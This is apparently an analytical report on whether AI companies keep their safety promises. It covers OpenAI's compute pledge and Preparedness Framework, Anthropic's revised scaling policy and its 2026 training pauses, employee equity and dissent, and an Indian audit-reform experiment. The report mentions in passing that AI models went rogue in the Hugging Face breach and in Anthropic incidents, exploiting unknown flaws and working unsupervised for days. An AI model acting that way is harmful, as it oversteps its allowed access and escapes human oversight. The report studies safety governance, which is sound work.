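*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI's Superalignment team never received anything close to the promised 20%, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. The team got a much smaller share through the company's normal quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

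OpenAI could easily avoid keeping its promise because nobody had defined it. One source said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the final year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI hadn't yet broken the promise when it disbanded the team, although doing so removed the obvious recipient.

On another reading, the promise would soon have become easier to keep. It covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total had doubled every year, 5% of the 2023 amount would have been less than 1% of the total three years later. Managers refused to provide the chips at the beginning, when the promise was hardest to keep because the same chips could train or run products.

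OpenAI may have honestly misjudged how many spare chips it would have, and managers who refused one request at a time may never have added up the refusals. Self-interest fits the pattern better, because each refusal freed chips for other work and the team had no agreed figure to cite in response. The executives involved presumably knew about such a public promise, so deliberate disregard is a more serious possibility here than in most of OpenAI's release decisions. This would be easier to establish if the promise had included a schedule.

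The sources disagree about when the trouble began. Five said it worsened after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then lost his influence. Another said the team had lacked chips from the start. If the five are right, keeping the promise had depended partly on Sutskever's ability to argue for it.

### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, committed the company to pausing if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed that commitment. The table's wording of the pause clause comes from PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

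| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that aren't ready | Anthropic must "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" | Anthropic promises a delay only in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors |
| Acceptable risk | Anthropic keeps its own models' risk acceptable, whatever other developers do | Anthropic recommends standards for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
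| Future safeguards | Conditions for training and releasing models | Public goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Publication | Summaries of test results | A Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic promises to delay until its own safety case is strong enough in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety. Neither promise applies if even one careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to hurry is greatest, or if Anthropic is unsure about its rivals. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure about them.

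Anthropic mainly argues that one company's restraint may not make the world safer, because if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Several of the race models support the view that a firm's restraint achieves little if its rivals don't respond. But every company in a race can use this argument, including the one in front.

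The company also gives reasons based on experience. Its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Governments had acted slowly. Some of the safeguards the company had planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build. It cites a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible".

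The last of these is a good reason to rewrite the promise, because a promise that nobody can keep is worth little. Inconclusive tests are a weaker reason, because a company that can't tell whether its models are dangerous could respond with more caution. Anthropic answers that ambiguous evidence won't persuade other developers to stop too, so this reason also depends on competition.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay published on the same day as the new policy, says that earlier versions of the policy already warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The essay predicts that some readers will be upset because they had thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did before he heard the Sirens. But Anthropic could always amend its policy, whereas Odysseus had ordered his crew to ignore him if he asked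 them to untie him.

Honest learning and self-interest are both plausible explanations for Anthropic's change, and both probably contributed. The company cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Deliberate disregard is unlikely, because Anthropic announced and explained the change, and made it before it had to pause under the old rule.

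### OpenAI's highest risk level

OpenAI left its promise to stop development in place, but nobody outside the company could tell whether the promise applied. "Critical" is the highest risk level in its *Preparedness Framework*. For hacking, it covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or one that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI has promised to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

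After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, several outside experts argued that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level of the company's framework, because they had exploited a previously unknown flaw and worked without human help for days. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, thought that "a plain reading" of the framework put the models at that level. He also saw room for dispute, because the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the models may not have exploited the most severe kind. When asked for Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, whether the models had reached the Critical level, OpenAI didn't answer but said it was conducting a review.

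Waiting for the review was reasonable, since the facts were only days old. But OpenAI had also faced a dispute over the wording in February, when critics said it had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this model had not demonstrated that ability. Both readings may have been sincere, but OpenAI had an interest in the looser one, because the stricter one would have required it to add safeguards.

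By August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, its next model, might reach the Critical level for hacking, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This suggests that OpenAI may be willing to apply the Critical label to its own models. But the halt clause is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI can end a halt by writing its own specification of what the safeguards should be.

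The reported breakup of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which the company disputes, could affect who applies the framework in future. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, an AI-generated summary of press coverage, describes OpenAI moving the team's duties to other groups as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

If the report is right, the effect depends on where the duties went. Moving the search for dangers into product teams would go against Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate it from work that is easier to measure, but moving it into other safety teams might do no harm and might spread expertise. A reorganisation is therefore weak evidence of motive, especially when it is disputed.

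### Pauses and delays in 2026

Companies also accepted delays for the sake of safety that year. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports that the largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller runs continued. Altman, usually an advocate of fast progress, said the breach was the first security failure he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

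A two-week pause matters when rivals are only months apart. But by then OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, because another breach would have hurt it badly while state attorneys general were investigating the first. The pause shows that the company would give up time after a public accident, but it is little evidence of what the company would do when a danger had only been predicted.

Anthropic paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, one during a British government test. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), the company had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, months before those incidents.

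On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a further delay. The company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted this and that the company would use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. They had been working on making models more capable, so the move takes staff time away from that work even if the delay turns out to be short.

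Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that such a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. The figure is so low because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can start the postponed run with better methods.

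Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the forecasters could both be right, since he is measuring Anthropic's position relative to its competitors and they are measuring how soon anyone reaches dangerous capabilities. Neither measure accounts for the delay's stated purpose of improving security. If six more weeks of security work stopped a thief from copying the model, the benefit could be large even if the delay barely changed when the technology arrived.

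Anthropic has made a smaller promise that may achieve more. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help with AI research. Lifland expects that doing so throughout the period in which AI takes over that research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's. The estimates assume that the wait continues, but Anthropic calls it an experiment.

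Self-interest could also favour a delay. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined because of a particular responsible practice, so restraint can help a company hire. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown, and a leader loses less than its rivals if everybody slows down. That argument is weaker for the November delay, which applied only to Anthropic.

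Outsiders can't easily check how much the pause slowed Anthropic down. One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a model and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a sham, an employee would probably expose it. Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', which could let them compare the original schedule with the new one.

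Anthropic had removed its general commitment to pause months before it paused, and OpenAI had not declared any model Critical when it stopped. Both companies therefore acted largely at their own discretion. It is encouraging that they made sacrifices their written rules didn't clearly require, but voluntary pauses happen only if the people in charge want them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

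### Whether revisions favour the companies

If companies revised their rules only because they had learned something, some rules would become stricter and others looser. Stelling et al. found that several commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

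A rough count of eight changes to Anthropic's policy only slightly supports this suspicion. Four loosened the policy. In 2024, Anthropic changed the trigger for a full assessment from three months of accumulated improvements to six. It also changed a threshold for autonomous abilities so that reaching it led to more testing and preparation instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards. In 2026, it dropped the commitment to pause and then the promise of "separate internal reviewers".

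Three changes made the policy stricter: a new threshold for models that speed up AI research, regular Risk Reports, and outside review of some of those reports. In the remaining change, Anthropic replaced fixed tests with a requirement that staff argue a model was well below the threshold. This change is hard to classify as stricter or looser because it gave staff more discretion but also put the burden of proof on them.

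Four of the seven clear changes loosened a rule and three tightened one. If each change were equally likely to go either way, at least four would be looser half the time, so the count is no evidence of bias. A different choice of changes would also alter it. The content of the changes is more suggestive of bias. Three of the four loosened rules could have delayed training or a release, while two of the three tightened ones mainly require the company to publish more or let outsiders comment.

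Honest learning from experience could produce the same pattern. Staff notice a rule that is too strict every time it holds them up, but they may not notice one that is too lax until an accident. Even an unbiased company would therefore find more reasons to relax its rules than to tighten them. Anthropic gave a reason of this kind for lengthening its assessment period, saying that the three-month rule had made teams put frequent tests ahead of more thorough ones.

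Timing would be better evidence. Relaxing a rule just before a model would trigger it looks more like convenience than relaxing it when no model is close. By this standard the February revision is suspicious, because Anthropic wrote that its models had "clearly approached" some thresholds and that it wanted to change the policy before reaching the higher levels. The timing isn't conclusive, though, because a conscientious company would also check whether it could keep its old promise when that promise was about to restrict it. An outside reviewer with access to internal test results and drafts of the policy could see whether the evidence that a rule was mistaken came before or after the forecast that it would delay a model.

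## What AI company employees say about equity and pressure

Employees of AI companies see drafts, test results and arguments that outsiders don't, and some have publicly described how money and pressure affect judgement there. They disagree most about equity, the shares and options that make up much of their pay.

### Whether to pay risk assessors in cash

Some critics argue that AI companies should pay cash, rather than shares, to the people who judge risk. A company's shares would probably fall if it stopped building or releasing models, so an employee who owns shares may make herself much poorer by calling a model too dangerous.

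Joe Carlsmith studied AI risk for about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, before taking a job at Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he acknowledged that equity could make him less willing to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value. One reader asked why he would take the equity at all, since refusing it seemed a basic precaution for someone whose work might show that a model was unsafe.

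In his reply, he agreed that the conflict of interest was real, especially for leaders, who have the most shares and influence. He added that equity can do harm without biasing anyone's beliefs, because what is best for a shareholder may not be best for the world. He decided to accept the shares for now and reconsider if his role changed. He wanted to give some of the money away, but he also valued the security and freedom it would bring and being able to help his family.

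Another Anthropic employee, who had pledged half of their equity to charity, replied that the equity hardly affected their decisions. They couldn't recall ever thinking about their shares when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. They thought living in Berkeley or San Francisco influenced a person's views on AI at least ten times as much as equity did. When someone objected that people don't notice everything that influences them, the employee conceded the point and listed other likely sources of bias, including a stable, high-status job and the pleasure of having inside knowledge.

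Experiments on unnoticed bias support the objection, since participants badly underestimated how much their role had shifted their judgement. But the experiments also support the employee's claim about surroundings, because agents paid a fixed fee still favoured their clients.

The employee argued that their own shares add little to their bias, because colleagues will give far more to similar causes and the employee already wants those gifts to be big. If so, the problem looks larger, because paying one tester in cash instead of shares would leave most of her interest in the share price intact. Anthropic also adds three dollars for each dollar that relatively early employees donate, on up to half of their equity. A generous employee could therefore feel that more depends on the share price than a selfish one does.

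Even a small improvement might justify paying risk assessors in cash instead of equity, because few people do this work. One participant in the debate estimated that mid-level engineers at the large companies earn $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. At that rate, replacing the equity of 50 assessors would cost around $28 million a year, which is very little for a company that has just raised $81 billion.

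A more serious objection is that shares can make a warning more credible. If an assessor owns shares, she stands to lose money along with the colleagues she is warning, which shows that she means it. They may also be more inclined to listen to one of their own. A well-run company would act on the size of the risk, not the loyalty of the person reporting it. The person who raised the objection agreed but doubted that real companies work that way, and still favoured paying assessors in cash.

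A policy of paying safety staff in cash instead of equity would have to include higher salaries. If staff voluntarily gave up their equity and got nothing in return, safety jobs would pay far less than other research jobs and would lose good candidates who care about money as well as safety. Even if testers were paid in cash, the chief executive would still own shares.

### What Jacob Coxon gave up

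Employees who leave before their shares vest lose them. Axios' *Scoop* reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months at the company and two months before any of his shares would have vested.

Suppose $500,000 of an employee's shares will vest in two months. She loses them if she resigns in protest today but keeps them if she waits. She can put off acting on the danger without changing her mind about it. But more shares usually vest later, which gives her another reason to wait, and waiting is more comfortable if she believes the company is careful.

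Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In posts that reached more than 100 million people, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

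He told Axios that he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still has equity in OpenAI, so damage to Anthropic could in principle benefit him. But he criticised both companies and was harsher about OpenAI's staff.

Giving up money is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but not that he was right. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". His testimony is evidence of pressure at Anthropic, but not of a safety decision that the pressure had changed. As a critic with no Anthropic shares to protect, he had good reason to mention such a decision, so his statement counts slightly in the company's favour. However, four months is a short time to see one.

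Coxon also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which he thought could help justify pressing ahead. This could be motivated reasoning, since hurrying looks more responsible when a rival seems more frightening. But some fear of rivals is reasonable in a close race, and Coxon gave no example of a threat that colleagues had exaggerated.

Two senior researchers who still work at Anthropic publicly supported some of his claims. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

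If Marks is right, equity doesn't simply make people deny the danger, because senior staff usually have the most shares. But his remark is only an impression of his colleagues, and an employee gives up little by believing that AI is dangerous in general. Huamani (2026) notes in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that sceptics even see such warnings as a way to make the products seem all-powerful. An employee could sincerely fear extinction and still assume that the next model is safe when the evidence is unclear.

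### OpenAI's exit agreements

Vested shares normally belong to the employee for good, but until 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements put them at risk. William Saunders, who worked on the company's alignment teams for three years, writes that departing employees could lose vested equity worth millions of dollars if they said anything negative about OpenAI. He adds that the company kept the agreements secret from current employees and refused to negotiate. Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, gave up equity worth 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign the agreement.

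OpenAI took steps to withdraw these terms after they became public and people inside and outside the company objected. Saunders is a critic, but the withdrawal supports his account of what the agreements contained. He had planned to leave quietly, but says the agreement destroyed his trust in the company.

Many companies ask departing staff not to criticise them, so OpenAI's lawyers may have seen the clause as a routine way to protect its reputation. The secrecy and the threat to vested shares are harder to explain that way. They suggest that someone knew employees would object, although hiding a contract term is different from hiding a danger in a model.

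The agreements could still have affected safety decisions. Saunders says, for example, that OpenAI could have fired a dissenting member of its Safety Advisory Group and then used their shares to stop them from telling the public or the government about the dispute. There is no evidence that this happened, but a member who knew it was possible would have had a reason to keep quiet.

The agreements also make the public record harder to interpret. An employee who left OpenAI before the withdrawal and said nothing may have had no complaints, or may have been unable to afford losing their equity by voicing them.

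### How hiring and departures change a company

A company's views on risk can change through hiring and departures, even if no employee changes their mind. Some writers on AI argue that a company made up entirely of decent people could take risks most of them would reject, without anyone planning it. People who are very worried about AI don't apply, or they apply and seem a poor fit. Worried employees lose arguments, get fewer resources and eventually leave.

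A hypothetical example shows how fast this could happen. A company has 1,000 employees, 30% of whom are seriously worried about its models. Each year, 20% of the worried employees and 10% of the others leave. The company doubles in size every year, and 15% of new hires are worried.

| | Employees | Worried employees | Worried share | Chance that a random panel of five has no worried member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
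| Start | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 17% |
| After one year | 2,000 | 410 | 20% | 32% |
| After two years | 4,000 | 664 | 17% | 40% |

The number of worried employees more than doubles, but their share of the workforce falls, so a review panel becomes much more likely to have none. Hiring accounts for most of the fall. Even if worried employees left no faster than the others, their share would drop to 18%. In a fast-growing company, worried people who never apply can lower that share more than those who resign publicly.

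An OpenAI employee who replied to the argument confirmed parts of it. The employee wrote that many people who fear an AI catastrophe refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who care most tend to become stressed and leave. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year the employee had worked there, and new staff from Google and Amazon brought those companies' cultures with them.

But the employee did not think a taboo or purge explained this. Most people see their job as just a job, and an average Amazon employee probably has no strong views on delivery drones either. The employee knew of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably dismissed for acting on fears of catastrophe, and the circumstances were complicated. The three safety staff OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026 might be further examples, though the company gives a different reason.

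According to the same employee, most of the worried people who left did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy. Another participant replied that sidelining people is a way of filtering them out. Both could be right. OpenAI's managers may have been thinking only of that quarter's budget when they refused the superalignment team's requests for chips, but the refusals gave the team's members a reason to leave.

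Saunders describes a meeting that shows what a company can lose through such departures. The first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework didn't rule out releasing a model at the Critical risk level. A senior executive asked whether staff couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several others argued for a commitment not to release models at the two highest risk levels unless the company could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted it. He writes that "many or all" of the people who spoke up have since left, so a similar proposal might meet less resistance today.

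One departure can also lead to another. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher at OpenAI, worked closely with Miles Brundage, the head of its AGI readiness team. Brundage resigned in October 2024, and Campbell left soon afterwards, citing changes in the company's culture, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. The Next Web counts three safety-related teams that OpenAI closed between May 2024 and February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four more senior people who left safety, alignment and ethics roles, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, the former head of mission alignment.

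None of this proves that OpenAI's judgement got worse. If the people who left had overestimated the danger, their departure may have made the company's average view more accurate. Some joined rival companies and may have made those more cautious. Anthropic may instead have a problem because so many safety researchers have gathered there, and Carlsmith lists groupthink among the risks of such a concentration.

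### David Robinson's criticism

David Robinson left OpenAI in autumn 2026 after three and a half years. He had helped draft the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, so he knew the release process better than most critics.

In an essay for *The Atlantic*, published on October 3, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a model, looks for problems and strengthens its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his argument that this method guarantees periodic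 failures and that "the scale of those failures is growing" as models become more capable. He wants safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation.

OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company had paused some training that summer, which supports its reply, but only after the Hugging Face breach. A pause after a failure also fits Robinson's description of trial and error.

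Robinson describes production pressure but doesn't accuse anyone of hiding a known danger. He and the company could honestly disagree about method, since learning from small failures works well for most software. The dispute is about whether the next failure will be small. Ordinary self-interest may have influenced the company's answer, because the method it considers safe also lets it launch quickly.

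The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blames the company's culture rather than a missing rule. This conclusion is convenient for him because he helped write the rules. But he could also have reached it by watching colleagues apply those rules 12 times, and it fits other evidence, such as executives telling staff that tests had to move as fast as possible.

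Some readers responded that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. This would be useful, but it wouldn't settle whom to believe. Critics who still hold shares are arguing against their own financial interest. Those who have sold can be honest without hurting the value of their holdings, but they may have waited to speak until they had no money at stake.

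### The employee letter of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of competing AI companies published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,300 by September. The signatories wrote that AI development might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that every company faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development.

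*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the workers, as saying that "they don't want a pause". They didn't ask any company to slow down immediately, but wanted the option of a pause later, on terms that would also bind rival companies.

The share of staff who signed varied widely. The figures below come from a count that thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employee numbers in that count are from LinkedIn.

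| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind (including some Google staff) | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign the letter as OpenAI's. This fits the idea that worried people prefer to work at Anthropic, but its chief executive and several co-founders also signed, which made signing easier for the rest of the staff. The letter doesn't show how many employees agreed with it, because the 90% or more who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen it or had jobs unrelated to research.

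The signatures are strong evidence that many people at rival companies feel the same competitive pressure. They are weak evidence of courage, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter and its wording was mild enough for people with very different fears to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, called the letter "softpedaling".

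Earlier letters were riskier to sign. In June 2024, only 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a call for a "right to warn" the public about AI, according to Robins-Early, in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*. They criticised the industry's safety oversight and asked for stronger whistleblower protection. Concern had probably grown by 2026, but more people also signed then because signing a letter is much safer when one's employer supports it.

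TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that in early 2026, nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. The companies were reportedly negotiating for that work at the time. Employees will therefore sometimes publicly oppose a profitable deal, at least when many colleagues join them and the question is one of principle. The letter doesn't show that an employee would object alone to a colleague's reading of a test result.

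### Surveys of researchers

A survey can reach people who would never sign a letter or resign. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers about the dangers of AI and received 738 responses, a response rate of about 17%. According to Nolan, the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

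Because the response rate was so low, the result could be well off if worried researchers were more or less likely than others to answer. The survey's questions were about the technology, not working conditions, so it can't show how many engineers have felt pressure to approve something they doubted. But it does show that concern about extreme risks was common among researchers in general, not only among people who later resigned in protest. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is close to the survey's higher figure, though he was answering a narrower question four years later.

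### Who speaks and who stays silent

The number of public resignations is very weak evidence of how many employees share the same concerns, because it also depends on how willing those employees are to speak out. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees and ten of them leave with public warnings. If one in ten concerned employees speaks out, only 1% of the staff are concerned. If fear or money keeps all but one in 200 concerned employees silent, the figure is 20%.

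Employees who stay have several reasons to keep quiet besides their shares. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI researchers who tried to publish work on the risks of AGI, and said that the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was considered fit to publish. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI didn't respond to a request for comment. Carlsmith agreed to get Anthropic's approval for writing about his work there, but may write freely on other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also expects informal pressure, and says he would treat a real loss of freedom to write as a strong reason to leave.

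Employees also can't easily judge which warnings are safe to give. After OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information, Achiam, who had left in July, argued that the type of information mattered and that the company had disclosed too little about it. Employees who don't know what information they can share may withhold warnings they could safely have given.

Testimony is also often vague. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote on leaving in February 2026 that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He didn't say exactly why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. His remark could refer to serious compromises or to the ordinary frustrations of an idealistic workplace. Saunders's account of the framework meeting is stronger evidence,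 because it describes a particular decision that others who were there could confirm or deny.

Some evidence of bias doesn't depend on people's insight into their own motives. Employees at several AI companies believe that the world is safer if their company stays ahead, because its rivals would be less careful. At most one group can be right that its own company is the most careful. Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, but so would people's tendency to join the company they already trust most. Carlsmith joined Anthropic partly because he preferred its attitude to safety, and he had published his main views on AI risk before he had any of its shares. Anyone can compare those views with what he writes after several years there, although a change could also mean he had learned something.

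## Tests of safeguards against biased safety judgements

An employee who sincerely believes that her company is the most careful has no reason to correct her own bias, so safeguards have to be built into how the company makes decisions. Some safeguards remove the interest by giving the judgement to someone who gains nothing from either answer. Others leave the interest in place but check the judgement, for example by having someone else repeat a test. The rest only ask people to be careful. In studies of all three types, the largest improvement came from a reform of pollution audits in India that both removed the interest and checked the work. Reminders and disclosure helped much less, and disclosure sometimes made the bias worse.

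### How factories in Gujarat bought their audits

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting factories to have their emissions audited every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the results to the factory and to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor who reported illegal pollution could therefore expect to lose a customer.

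Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. Factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly $800. This happened under rules that looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to work.

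*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different auditing system, which the researchers ran with the regulator. They randomly moved about half of 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new rules.

| Part of the system | Normal rules | Reformed rules | Type of safeguard |
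|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chooses | The researchers assign an auditor at random | Removes the interest |
| Payment | The factory pays a price it negotiates | A central fund pays a flat fee of about $900 | Removes the interest |
| Repeat checks | Very little oversight | Engineers from independent colleges repeat 20% of the readings, unannounced | Checks the judgement |
| Accuracy bonus, from the second year | None | The fee ranges from about $700 to $1,050, depending on how closely an auditor's readings match the repeat checks | Rewards accuracy, using the checks |

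The researchers also sent engineers to repeat measurements at factories that had stayed under the old rules, to find out how honest the normal audits were. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

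The best explanation for this gap is deliberate misreporting for money. Factories that cleaned up for a visit would not land just below the limit so often, and honest measurement errors would fall on both sides of it. The low audit prices also suggest that many auditors invented their figures. Part of the gap may still be honest, because factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters properly that day.

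### What the reform achieved

Under the new rules, the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as legal fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the factories with the new rules, where their income didn't depend on the factory. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

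About three in ten factories filed no audit report in a given year, and the most polluting ones may have been the least likely to file. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of factory that failed to report, the fall in false reports shrank from 23 percentage points to a still large 19. Some cheating also continued after the reform. Auditors under the new rules placed 39% of their particle readings just under the limit, while the engineers found only 14% in that range.

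The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories with reformed audits than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group also influence the estimate. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

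The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the worst polluters made nearly all the cuts. This happened because the regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70% of the cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those where a factory was less than 50% over. Accurate audits changed behaviour only where somebody was likely to act on them. Similarly, an AI company would gain little from perfectly honest testers if its executives launched the model regardless of the test results.

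The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air. They warn that these figures rely on strong assumptions.

### Which parts of the reform mattered

The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together because there were too few factories to test each one separately, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues expected them to work best in combination. With random assignment alone, auditors paid less than the cost of the work would still be tempted to invent readings. With repeat checks alone, auditors known for leniency would still attract more customers.

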